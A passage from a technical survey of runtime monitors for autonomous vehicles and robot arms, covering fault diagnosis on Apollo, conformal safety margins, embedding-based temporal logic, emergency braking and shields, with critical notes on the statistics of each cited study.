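Temporal tests help identify brief faults. If the camera and lidar are both wrong in one frame and right in the next, a monitor using only the first frame might identify the radar as faulty. The temporal tests fail for the camera and lidar but pass for the radar, so the two frames together show which two sensors were wrong.

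The higher number is misleading for lasting faults, because a camera fault that lasts ten frames counts as ten faults, far above the guarantee of 3. The monitor would still find this fault, because the three tests within each frame identify the camera as faulty every time. But the single-frame guarantee already covers that diagnosis without stacking.

Suppose the camera and lidar share a blind spot and both miss the same pedestrian in all ten frames. The camera-lidar test passes, both comparisons with the radar fail, and all temporal tests pass because no output changes. A radar that reports a phantom pedestrian in all ten frames would produce the same results. The smallest explanation is a radar fault, which requires ten active failure modes instead of twenty, and observing a hundred frames would not change that diagnosis.

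Treating a lasting fault as one failure mode for the whole window would make the count more sensible but also bring κ back to 1. Repeating the same comparisons can still reduce the effect of random test errors, which the deterministic theory leaves out.

### A bound on the average number of mistakes

If tests can fail or pass at random, as in the Noisy-OR model, almost any set of faults can produce any syndrome, so κ is generally zero. Antonante and colleagues therefore also give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee on the expected number of mistakes per diagnosis, where a mistake is a failure mode that the monitor wrongly marks as active or inactive.

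An engineer runs the monitor on n labeled graphs and calculates the average number of mistakes. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true average is then no higher than

observed average + N × √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where N is again the number of failure modes. The second term is a safety margin that shrinks as the number of graphs grows. The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, and makes no assumption about how the tests work.

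Antonante and colleagues conclude that most of their monitors should make fewer than one mistake on average. Their best monitor makes about 0.4 mistakes per graph across the 12 output failure modes. With 165 test graphs, the margin at 95% confidence is 12 × √(3.69 / 330), or about 1.3, so the upper bound on its average is 1.7 mistakes per graph. Lowering that bound below 1 at the same confidence would take more than 700 test graphs.

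The formula also requires the graphs to be independent samples from the same distribution as future driving. Graphs recorded 0.3 seconds apart in the same scene are not independent, and if ten neighbouring graphs carry only as much information as one, the margin roughly triples to 4. Simulated scenarios designed to stress perception have a different mix of faults from ordinary driving, so a bound computed from them does not apply to real driving. The monitor must also not have been trained on the graphs, or the observed average will be too low.

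A low average number of mistakes is also less impressive when faults are rare. If a graph has 12 failure modes and one is active on average, a program that always reports "no fault" averages one mistake per graph.

Corollary 23 incorrectly turns the bound into a probability that a single diagnosis contains at most γ mistakes. Suppose a monitor makes no mistakes in half of all cases and two in the other half. Its average is 1, and with enough data the corollary would imply at most 1.1 mistakes in almost every case, although half the cases have two. Engineers can get a valid guarantee by counting the share of test graphs with more than γ mistakes and applying Hoeffding's inequality to that share. With 165 independent graphs and 95% confidence, the true share is at most 10.6 percentage points higher than the observed one.

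Both κ and the PAC bound give every failure mode the same weight, however dangerous it is. Antonante's doctoral thesis, *Reliable Robotic Perception* (2024), addresses this with a framework that identifies faults during operation and assesses the risk they pose to the vehicle.

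## Tests of perception monitors in driving simulators

A driving simulator provides exact ground truth, so researchers can count both the failures a monitor misses and its false alarms. They can also stage situations that are rare or dangerous on real roads and see whether the vehicle crashes. Antonante and colleagues used a simulator to test their diagnostic graphs on Apollo. In some later tests, an alarm also makes the vehicle brake. These tests are closed-loop because the monitor's output changes what the sensors record next.

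### Apollo in the LGSVL simulator

Apollo version 7 drove a simulated car with a lidar, a radar and a front camera in LGSVL, an open-source simulator. The monitor compared all six pairs of outputs from the three obstacle detectors and the fusion module.

The team designed ten difficult scenes and varied the time of day and the weather. The scenes include a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck blocking the lane, two turkeys walking onto the road, cars cutting in, and a cyclist crossing at a junction. Apollo itself made the errors in response to these scenes.

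The comparison includes two simple baselines. When a test fails, the first marks every failure mode in the test's scope as active. The second ranks the modules by reliability (radar, fusion, lidar, camera) and attributes the failure only to the lower-ranked of the two modules involved. The table gives the percentage of failure modes that each method classified correctly.

| Method | Outputs | Modules | All | All, two stacked graphs |
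|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7 | 83.0 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| Graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 96.5 | 82.0 | 92.8 | 92.7 |
| Baseline with reliability ranking | 94.7 | 85.6 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| Deterministic | 93.7 | 83.2 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| Simple baseline | 89.1 | 72.1 | 84.9 | 83.9 |

The paper's text calls 96.7% the factor graph's overall accuracy, but that figure covers outputs only.

The factor graph's precision was 85.2% and its recall 67.1%. Together with the accuracy for outputs, these figures imply that 146 of the 1,980 output failure modes in the test set were active. The factor graph detected 98 of them and wrongly reported 17 inactive ones. Because faults are rare, a program that always reported "no fault" would have been 92.6% accurate, just below the deterministic method and above the simple baseline.

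The methods ranked differently on fault detection, which means deciding only whether any fault is present. The deterministic method and both baselines were right in 89.1% of test graphs, because they report a fault as soon as one test fails. The factor graph was right in 88.5% when judged by its verdicts on outputs, but in only 64.9% when judged by its verdicts on modules. These two figures should be equal, since the labels mark a module as faulty exactly when its output is wrong. In at least 39 of the 165 test graphs, the factor graph therefore reported a fault among the outputs but none among the modules, or the reverse. Antonante and colleagues recommend the factor graph for identification and a simpler method for detection.

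Stacking two graphs raised the factor graph's overall accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points and lowered the accuracy of the deterministic method and both baselines. The clearest gain was in precision for outputs, where the best method's score rose from about 90% to 97%. The stacked graphs had their own test set, so differences of a percentage point or less may be due to chance.

All the methods were fast enough, since the tests ran only every 0.3 seconds. The factor graph method took 0.8 milliseconds on a single graph. For two stacked graphs, the paper gives 2.5 milliseconds in its results table and 3.8 in the text. Every other method took less than 4 milliseconds except one very deep neural network, which took 20 to 25.

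### A deer on the road

In another scenario, a deer crossed a straight road in front of the car. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision and correctly identified the camera as the faulty sensor. The car was travelling at 8.4 m/s before the impact. Braking at 6 m/s², it would have needed 1.4 seconds and about 6 metres to stop.

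The alarm then stopped for a few metres. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and the camera and lidar both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the test passed. The alarm resumed when the radar detected the deer again. A vehicle that released the brakes whenever an alarm ended could have accelerated towards the deer.

In ten further runs in different light and weather, the monitor gave an average of 7.5 seconds' warning, with no false alarms. But it was not connected to the brakes, so the claim that the car could have stopped comes from a calculation. Ten runs of a scene with a real hazard are also weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary driving.

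The team kept only the deer scenario out of training. All other test graphs came from the same ten scenarios as the training graphs, which makes the results look better than they would on new roads. Apollo's camera detector was trained on real Waymo images, so some of its errors may come from the simulator's rendering, and some errors it would make with real cameras may never appear in the simulator. The team also chose the scenes, so the mix of failures differs from that in ordinary traffic.

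### Ranking failures by collision risk

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much a perception failure increases the danger of the vehicle's current plan, so that the vehicle doesn't have to stop every time it misses a car on a side street.

Their method compares the perceived scene with a plausible scene in which the suspected failure has been corrected, for example by adding a missed car. A neural network predicts 1,000 possible futures for each scene. Each future gets a cost, which depends on how close other road users come and how they move relative to the vehicle. If A is the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in the plausible one, the relative scenario risk is

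Pr(B > θ, given that A ≤ θ)

The threshold θ is set so that a share p (such as 99%) of the perceived futures have a cost of at most θ. The vehicle's planner in effect allows that level of risk.

A and B are related because the two scenes share most of their road users, but the exact relationship is unknown. The method therefore uses a lower bound that holds for any relationship. The bound is 1 − F/p when F, the share of plausible futures with a cost of at most θ, is below p. Suppose a missed car is about to cross the vehicle's path and F is only 5%. The bound is then 1 − 0.05/0.99, or about 95%, which exceeds the alarm limit of 90%. If the missed car is parked on a side street, F is about 99%, so the bound is close to zero and there is no alarm.

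The team inserted failures into 100 scenarios in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded drives. The failures included missed and phantom obstacles, wrong speeds and errors in the vehicle's own position. The vehicle crashed in 24 scenarios. The counts below are derived from the published results.

| Method | Crashes with an alarm (of 24) | False alarms (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative scenario risk, p = 0.99 | 22 | 5 |
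| Relative scenario risk, p = 0.95 | 23 | 11 |
| Collision probability | 22 | 57 |
| Worst-case reachability | 23 | 71 |

The reachability method assumes that the vehicle and the other road user both try to collide, so it raised an alarm in almost every scenario. The best version of the new method gave 4.7 seconds of warning on average, with a median of 3.0. It took 0.29 seconds to compute, far longer than the diagnosis in the Apollo experiment.

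The published formula fails for the best result, which uses p = 0.99. To allow for sampling error, the formula uses the cost below which a share p + 0.039 of the perceived futures lies. This works at p = 0.95, but at p = 0.99 the share exceeds 100%, so no such cost exists, the bound falls to zero and the monitor could never raise an alarm. Avoiding this would take about 15,000 samples instead of 1,000. The team's code presumably handles the case differently, but then the stated statistical guarantee does not cover the result.

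The experiment also made the risk estimator's task easy. The plausible scenes came from ground truth with a little added noise, such as 20 centimetres in position, which assumes that another monitor had already identified the failure correctly. The Apollo monitor, which found 67% of active output failures, would often have supplied a wrong scene or none. Because only crashes count as high risk, the method gives little weight to a phantom obstacle that makes the vehicle stop unnecessarily.

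### When the alarm brakes the vehicle

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) connected a monitor to the brakes in the CARLA simulator. The paper extends *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), in which a simple lidar algorithm without machine learning checks whether the neural network has missed an obstacle. Geometry guarantees that the algorithm detects obstacles taller than a certain height, which depends on their distance, and the vehicle must drive slowly enough to stop in time.

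To simulate a missed obstacle, the team recorded the network's driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the lane. The vehicle crashed in all ten runs without the monitor and in none of the ten with it. With so few runs, zero crashes is still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 26%.

When the obstacle stood in the next lane, where no braking was necessary, the original monitor still stopped the vehicle in nine out of ten runs. A version that also used the network's lane detection stopped it in three and only released the accelerator in the others, but this version relies on the lane detection being correct. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, which excludes a crossing pedestrian.

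*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two monitors in scenarios with moving road users in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders new camera views from real recordings. The first, RiskMonitor, is a small network that reads the internal vectors and predicted paths of UniAD, an end-to-end driving network. The second is a simpler rule that raises an alarm when a predicted box overlaps the planned path. An alarm from either monitor brakes the car to a standstill. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

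| Scenario | UniAD alone | With the overlap rule | With RiskMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Road user from the side | 70.0 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Oncoming road user | 85.2 | 81.6 | 55.6 |
| Average | 63.9 | 33.3 | 23.7 |

For stationary obstacles and side traffic, the simple rule does almost as well as the trained monitor. The trained monitor is better mainly in the frontal scenarios, where another road user approaches fast and the car must react early. Objects that perception has missed remain a weak point. They account for 11 to 21% of the colliding plans across four driving networks on nuScenes, and with UniAD the monitors detect few of these cases at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

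Braking can also replace one collision with another. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports results from 150 scenes in the simulator AlpaSim. Without emergency braking, the car caused a collision in 35 scenes. With it, 9 of these 35 scenes still ended in an at-fault collision, and in 11 others a vehicle behind hit the car. The benchmark does not count rear-end hits as the car's fault, so the at-fault rate alone overstates the benefit. Braking also introduced at-fault collisions in 3 of the 65 scenes that had received a full score without it.

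A monitor's alarm may not prevent a collision if the planner can overrule it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a scene with animals crossing the road in which a rule-based monitor requested braking. The software chose the planner's original path because it had a higher score, and the car hit the animals. Correct perception does not guarantee braking either. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), adding a stationary vehicle to 24 reconstructed scenes raised the rate of frontal collisions from about one in four runs to four in five, although the driving network could replan during the approach.

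### How often the vehicle would stop for nothing

NeuroNCAP cannot measure false stops because every scenario in it is dangerous. Even a program that braked at the start of each run would prevent many collisions. Xiong and colleagues measured false alarms separately, on 50 minutes of nuScenes recordings. With one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor warned of 34 to 54% of the episodes in which the planned path would have led to a collision, depending on the driving network. It warned of 71 to 84% when allowed one false alarm every 30 seconds. A vehicle that stopped for every alarm would be unusable at either rate.

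Simulator tests can measure both kinds of error if the scenes include ordinary traffic. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses the simulator's true state on 155 CARLA routes to count how often a vehicle fails to brake when it must and how often it brakes hard unnecessarily.

The largest set of trials comes from *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), which tests a last-resort lidar monitor that checks the space directly ahead. In trials where the car in front braked, the monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. Only 18 of these trials needed no braking, and the monitor braked in 4 of them. In trials with crossing road users, it missed 24% of 34,663 avoidable collisions and braked unnecessarily in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials (1.1%).

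In the crossing trials, 97% of the monitor's brake commands were therefore justified, but only because about a third of these trials would have ended in an avoidable collision. If only one in 10,000 crossings on a real road would end in such a collision, the same error rates would produce about 112 false stops and, on average, less than one justified stop per 10,000 crossings.

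## Temporal logic evaluated on images and learned embeddings

A monitor that reads a detector's object list cannot apply a rule to an object that is missing from the list. One alternative is to train a second neural network to estimate the quantities in the formula, such as the free distance ahead, directly from images. The monitor evaluates the formula on these estimates and subtracts a safety margin based on the network's errors on held-out recordings. This also works if the driving network does not output objects. But the second network can also miss a pedestrian, so the monitor's reliability depends largely on what the margin guarantees.

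### A safety margin from past errors

Conformal prediction calculates such a margin from recordings that the network did not see in training. Suppose the network estimates the gap to the vehicle ahead and the rule requires at least 5 metres. Only overestimates are dangerous. An engineer therefore picks one random moment in each of nine recordings and notes how much too high the estimate was, or zero if it was not too high. Sorted, the errors in metres are

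0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 2.0

For a bound that holds with 80% probability, the engineer takes the error at position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.9 metres. If the network later estimates a gap of 6.5 metres, the monitor reports a gap of at least 5.6 metres, and the rule is satisfied. For 90%, the position is 9 and the margin is 2.0 metres. The lower bound is then 4.5 metres, so the monitor can't confirm that the car is keeping its distance.

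*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains why this works. If the new moment comes from the same kind of recording as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any place when the ten errors are sorted. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case it is no larger than the margin. This holds however good or bad the network is, although a poor network gets a larger margin.

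A 95% bound would need the error at position 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there are only nine errors. Hoxha and colleagues' formula then takes the largest error, which no longer guarantees 95%. This problem does not arise with their 1,000 or more calibration recordings.

The stated probability is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, and an unlucky set gives too small a margin. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) calculate in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that with 1,000 calibration examples and a stated probability of 90%, the actual probability is typically between 88% and 92%.

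### Predicting current values or whole time spans

Hoxha and colleagues built two monitors on this principle for STL formulas about the past. Both use seven quantities, such as the clearance in different directions, and receive only the four latest images.

The rolling monitor's network estimates the seven current values, and the monitor stores them at every step. To evaluate "the front has been clear throughout the last 16 steps", the monitor takes the minimum of 17 stored values (the current one and 16 earlier ones).

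The semantic-basis monitor's network estimates the robustness of that whole statement at once. Hoxha and colleagues call such a statement a temporal atom. Seven quantities, five time spans and two operators ("always" and "eventually") give 70 atoms, while the rolling monitor stores 7 × 17 = 119 values. The team proves that if the monitor combines the atoms' values without ever enlarging their errors, no representation with less information would work for every formula that joins these atoms with "and" and "or".

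Estimating whole time spans is harder to learn. From four images, the network has to infer what happened in the 13 steps before them, including anything that has since left the picture. The semantic-basis monitor is also less flexible, because it would need a new atom and further training to evaluate the nested rule that a gap may dip if it recovers within a second, while the rolling monitor can evaluate that rule from the stored values.

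### Why one calibration can cover many formulas

The robustness of these formulas is a combination of minima and maxima. If the inputs to a minimum or maximum go down, the result can't go up. A monitor can therefore compute a lower bound on the whole formula's robustness by replacing every estimate with its lower bound.

Suppose the network estimates 3.0 for "front clear" and 1.2 for "left clear", each with a margin of 0.8, so the lower bounds are 2.2 and 0.4. The robustness of "front and left clear" is then at least 0.4, and that of "front or left clear" is at least 2.2. Both results hold whenever the two original bounds do, so neither formula needs its own calibration.

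But all 70 bounds must hold at the same time. To ensure this, Hoxha and colleagues scale the 70 errors in each calibration recording to make them comparable, then keep only the largest. The 90% probability then applies to all atoms together. A more common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate among the values. For a rule that covers 17 steps, each value would need a bound that holds with 99.4% probability, and the margins would be much larger.

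The formulas can't contain "not", because it would turn a lower bound into an upper bound. They also can't contain "if … then", unless the engineer adds the opposite of the "if" condition as a separate quantity.

The published results don't measure the effect of a single calibration, though. For its main results, the team calculated a separate margin for each formula from the stored errors. Calculating separate margins takes no new data or training, but the 90% applies to only one formula at a time. A margin shared by all formulas would be at least as large, and the monitors would confirm fewer safe moments.

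### Results at a crossroad and on Waymo data

The first test is a simulated crossroads where a robot drives towards a goal while three pedestrians approach. The monitors receive 64 × 64 pixel overhead images with added fog, compression artefacts and noise. A moment counts as certified if the lower bound is not negative.

| "Front clear" for the last … steps | Margin, rolling | Margin, semantic basis | Certified, rolling | Certified, semantic basis |
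|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| 16 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 60.0% | 87.4% |

The rolling monitor's margin must cover the largest error in the time span and therefore grows with the span. The semantic-basis monitor makes only one estimate for the whole span. A baseline with the Bonferroni correction certified 36.2% of moments for the longest rule.

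The second test uses 567 test recordings of 8.8 seconds each from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The team rendered the inputs as 64 × 64 pixel bird's-eye views of the vehicle and the surrounding road users, so they contain no glare, rain or dirt on the lens. A pedestrian missing from the recorded data would be missing from the drawing and the reference value, so the test could not reveal the error. The experiment therefore shows that the networks can read distances from drawings of real traffic, but not that they can find people in camera images.

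On this data, the semantic-basis monitor had the smaller margin for all three time spans of the "front clear" rule. Both monitors met the 90% guarantee for every formula. Some other figures are less informative than they look. For a lane-change rule that requires the front, left and right to be clear, the semantic-basis monitor certified 77% of moments with no false certifications. But the rule held at practically every moment in the test data, so a program that certified everything would also have made almost no errors.

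### A third of the unsafe moments certified as safe

A more revealing result concerns one of the three rules that Hoxha and colleagues class as safety-critical. The rule covers the current step and the previous four, and it held at 96% of the test moments. The semantic-basis monitor certified 85.0% of all moments as safe, and 98.5% of these certifications were correct. The approximate counts per 1,000 moments are below.

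| | Truly safe | Truly unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe | 837 | 13 |
| Not certified | 123 | 27 |

The monitor certified 13 of the 40 unsafe moments as safe. The paper gives the exact rate as 31.9%.

This doesn't contradict the 90% guarantee, which allows the lower bound to be too high at up to 100 of the 1,000 moments. Only 40 moments are unsafe, so the bound could be too high at all of them and still be valid at 96% of moments. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the same problem with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. A method that is always right for the larger group and always wrong for the smaller one is right for 90% of the population.

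A guarantee for each individual case would solve this, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact guarantee of that kind is impossible without assumptions about the data.

The rolling monitor has the larger margin for this rule and certifies only 71.9% of moments, but it passes just 10.4% of the unsafe ones. It would therefore be the safer choice here for a vehicle that relies on the certificate to keep driving, although Hoxha and colleagues count the semantic-basis monitor's smaller margin as an advantage.

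The team also tested a stricter calibration that uses the largest error in each recording, so that the bounds hold throughout at least 90% of recordings. Neither monitor then certified any unsafe moment, but the semantic-basis monitor certified only 52.0% of all moments. A vehicle that braked whenever the certificate was missing would brake almost half the time. An hour of driving contains about 409 stretches of 8.8 seconds, and even with this guarantee, around 41 of them could include a bound that is too high.

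### Calibrating on unsafe moments only

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) calibrate a warning system only on situations that turned out to be unsafe. This guarantees a limit on the share of unsafe situations that get no warning.

Suppose an engineer has 39 unsafe moments and sorts the network's estimates of the gap from lowest to highest. The monitor warns whenever a new estimate is no higher than the 38th. The estimate for a new unsafe moment is equally likely to take any of 40 places in the order, so the probability that it exceeds the 38th and the monitor gives no warning is 2 in 40, or 5%.

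Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 unsafe examples to limit missed warnings to 5%. Hoxha and colleagues had 1,066 calibration recordings for the Waymo test. If 4% of moments are unsafe, taking one random moment from each recording would yield about 43 unsafe examples, which should be enough to limit missed warnings to 5% instead of 31.9%.

Limiting missed warnings in this way causes more false alarms, and how many depends on the network. If the network gives some unsafe moments the same estimates as ordinary driving, the threshold has to be so high that the monitor also warns during ordinary driving. Luo and colleagues tested their method on nuScenes and Lyft data, with a motion predictor that forecasts whether another road user will come too close. The share of missed warnings stayed within the limit, and the false-alarm rate was below 1% in many settings. However, the predictor takes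 the current positions of road users as input, so the test does not cover errors in detecting them.

The guarantee also applies to each situation separately, so it does not rule out failures occurring together. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a driver who rarely faces more than one imminent collision, but more to the operator of a large fleet. In their driving data, failures were not strongly correlated.

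### Embedding Temporal Logic

Some conditions are hard to express as a physical quantity. For example, detecting whether a robot's gripper is holding a cup normally takes a specially trained classifier. Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) uses reference images instead. A pretrained encoder turns each image into an embedding, and similar scenes usually get similar embeddings. An ETL predicate is true if the current image's embedding is close enough to that of at least one reference image.

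*Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (2025) presents an early version of Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL). One of its formulas requires a robot to reach two places in order, each defined by a target embedding. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., 2026) adds a calibration method and tests on robot arms.

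In one of their examples, the reference images show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and the rule is that the gripper must never grasp it. The threshold is 0.409.

| Frame | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest reference image | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| Threshold minus distance | +0.082 | +0.035 | +0.006 | −0.018 |

"Always" takes the minimum, so the robustness is −0.018 (the paper gives −0.019). The monitor therefore reports a violation in frame 15, where the gripper has grasped the object. The size of this value is hard to interpret because a distance between embeddings has no physical unit.

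### Choosing the threshold

Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to set the threshold from labeled recordings. One picks the value with the highest F1 score on individual frames. The other uses conformal prediction to avoid missed detections. It takes the largest distance in each calibration recording among the frames where the condition is true, then chooses a threshold from these values as in the example with the nine errors. The predicate then has at least a 90% probability of detecting every frame in a new recording where the condition is true.

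The guarantee covers one predicate and does not limit false detections. If a formula uses two predicates, the probability of recognising every true frame for both may be as low as 80%.

Whether a generous threshold is cautious also depends on the formula. For "never enter the danger zone", it makes the monitor warn too often, but for "eventually put the cup down", it can make the monitor report success while the robot is still holding the cup.

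The conformal threshold doesn't always reduce missed detections, either. It did for a simulated car that had to reach a goal, raising recall from 83% to 93% but lowering precision from 87% to 79%. But in a simulated pick-and-place task, the F1 threshold found at least 99.9% of the true frames for both grasping and placing, while the conformal threshold found 88% for grasping and 92% for placing.

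### Results for robot arms

On three simulated robot-arm tasks, ETL had an average F1 score of 0.817 with the F1 threshold. The better of two other embedding-based monitors, logpZO, scored 0.790. With the conformal threshold, which provides a guarantee, ETL scored 0.789, no better than logpZO.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested ETL on DROID, a collection of real robot-arm recordings. They compared it with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, which they gave a frame and a description of the desired behavior and asked to judge whether the robot had completed the step.

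| | ETL | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 score | 0.813 | 0.390 |
| Frames classified correctly | 94.0% | 56.7% |
| Recordings with the steps in the right order | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The difference is large, but it comes from only five recordings, and Qwen2-VL did slightly better on one of them (0.585 against 0.531). Qwen2-VL was also a weak baseline. The version tested has 2 billion parameters and belongs to a model family published in 2024, so the result is limited evidence of how ETL compares with current vision-language models. ETL also benefited from an encoder trained on DROID itself, which separated the steps better than a general-purpose encoder.

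In a second DROID experiment, the embeddings did not separate the conditions. The experiment used 25 recordings of the robot grasping an object and then releasing it, 10 for calibration and 15 for testing. The predicate for "released" found every true frame, but its precision was only 16.2% and its accuracy 16.3%. These figures imply that the predicate was true in more than 99% of frames. An open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just released it.

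Even so, the monitor found the correct order of grasping and releasing in all 15 recordings. This result is almost meaningless, because a "released" predicate that is nearly always true will be true at some point after the grasp. The recordings included no failures, such as a robot that never lets go.

The predicate's definition makes the problem worse. "Released" means the gripper is open and was holding something earlier, but a single image can't show what happened before it was taken. A better predicate would be "gripper open", with the temporal formula requiring an earlier grasp.

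### When the calibration no longer fits

All these guarantees assume that the calibration recordings and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is plausible if an engineer draws them at random from the same collection, as Hoxha and colleagues did with their Waymo recordings, but not if the monitor is calibrated in summer and used in snow.

If every error in the nine-recording example doubled, only six would stay within the 0.9-metre margin, and the bound would hold about two thirds of the time instead of 80%. The monitor would not detect this, because the true gap is unknown during operation.

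Hoxha and colleagues suggest conformal methods that are robust to such shifts, but did not test them. Luo and colleagues note that their method needs so few examples that collecting a new calibration set is practical. Doing so still requires someone to notice that conditions have changed and to find 30 dangerous situations under the new conditions.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) presents a monitor for robot policies that uses recordings of familiar tasks to set alarm thresholds for unfamiliar ones. The paper acknowledges that exchangeability then holds only approximately, and it describes accepting this approximation as standard practice. The stated false-alarm rate is therefore an estimate rather than a guarantee.

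As with the diagnostic graphs, neighbouring frames are not independent examples. The relevant sample size for Hoxha and colleagues' Waymo calibration is therefore 1,066 recordings, although these contain more than 90,000 time steps.

### Logic as feedback or input

More recent work also applies logic to images, sometimes to train a model rather than to raise an alarm during operation. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to turn a driving image into true-or-false statements. A reasoning program then checks the expected consequences of possible actions against rules from the UK Highway Code, and the results are used as feedback to train a driving model. If the vision-language model misses a pedestrian, the driving model may receive positive feedback for a dangerous action.

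*FVScore* (2026) evaluates how well videos match the prompts that describe them. A language model splits the prompt into statements that must hold "always" or "eventually", and separate tools check motion, sound or which object is in front. This method is closer to searching a recording than to monitoring a vehicle.

*Logic-VLA* (2026) encodes an STL formula and feeds it to the robot's policy alongside the camera image and the instruction, so the policy can account for the formula when selecting an action. A separate monitor would still have to check whether the robot's behavior satisfies the formula. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) presents a monitor that uses a policy's internal activations, rather than a temporal formula, to estimate whether the robot will complete its task.

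## Monitoring learned controllers

A learned controller, often called a policy, is a neural network that maps observations or state estimates to actions. A monitor can check how the vehicle behaves under the network's control, whether the network's successive plans agree, and whether the conditions it was trained or verified under still hold. Each check needs its own formula, and an alarm means something different in each case.

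### Formulas for a lane-keeping controller

Suppose a lane-keeping network receives a camera image every 0.1 seconds and plans a car's steering angles for the next ten steps, but the car carries out only the first step before the network plans again. Let e be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres (positive to the left) and w its sideways speed to the left. The steering angle u is also positive to the left and excludes the steering needed to follow a bend in the road.

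The rule about behaviour covers both the car's state and the controller's actions:

□ ( |e| ≤ 0.8 ) ∧ □ ( (e > 0.5 ∧ w > 0) → ◇[0, 0.3] u < 0 )

In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide touches the line when it is 0.8 metres off centre, so the first part requires the car to stay in its lane. The second requires the controller to steer right within 0.3 seconds if the car is more than half a metre left of centre and still drifting left. A complete rule would also cover the right side. If the car keeps drifting left at 0.3 metres per second and the controller does not steer right, the second part fails 0.7 seconds before the first.

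For the rule about plans, let D be the largest difference in degrees between the latest plan and the previous one, over the nine steps that both cover:

□ ( D ≤ 3 )

For the rule about assumptions, suppose engineers have proved that the controller keeps the car in its lane at speeds v of 8 to 12 m/s. The proof requires the car to start within half a metre of the centre (e₀ is its starting position), and the network's estimate of e, written ê, to be at most 0.1 metres off:

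|e₀| ≤ 0.5 ∧ □ ( 8 ≤ v ≤ 12 ) ∧ □ ( |ê − e| ≤ 0.1 )

A car travelling at 13 m/s on a straight road breaks this rule without being in danger, but the proof no longer covers it. Disagreement between plans is also only a warning sign, since the car may still be driving well. The true value of e is unknown during operation, so a monitor can only estimate how likely the last part of the assumption rule is to hold.

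### Switching to a fallback or correcting single actions

The simplex architecture responds to an alarm by handing control to a simpler controller that engineers can verify. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. For lane keeping, the fallback might slow the car down and follow the lane with classical control methods. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module also switches back to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable. The condition for switching back should be stricter than the one for switching away, for example that |e| has stayed below 0.3 metres for two seconds. Otherwise, the car could keep alternating between the two controllers.

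A shield checks each action the learned controller proposes before the vehicle carries it out, and blocks or changes only the unsafe ones. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that terminology varies by field, and that in formal methods a "shield" may be a controller generated from a temporal-logic formula.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) computes a shield for a car near a pedestrian. The shield allows an action if its probability of avoiding a crash over the next k steps is at least λ times that of the best available action. A lookup table gives a safe alternative for each blocked action. Because the threshold is relative, the shield allows riskier actions when even the best action is dangerous. If λ is 0.9 and the best action has a 99% chance of avoiding a crash, other actions need at least 89.1%, but if the best action has only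 a 50% chance, an action with 45% is allowed.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) uses an absolute limit instead. Its shield allows an action only if the remaining risk, assuming the best possible later decisions, is at most λ. The paper proves that the total risk after n steps is then at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. At ten decisions a second, the bound after ten seconds is 63% for λ = 1% and 9.5% for λ = 0.1%, so λ has to be far below 1% for the bound to be useful. The proof also assumes that the shield always leaves at least one action, which an absolute limit cannot ensure.

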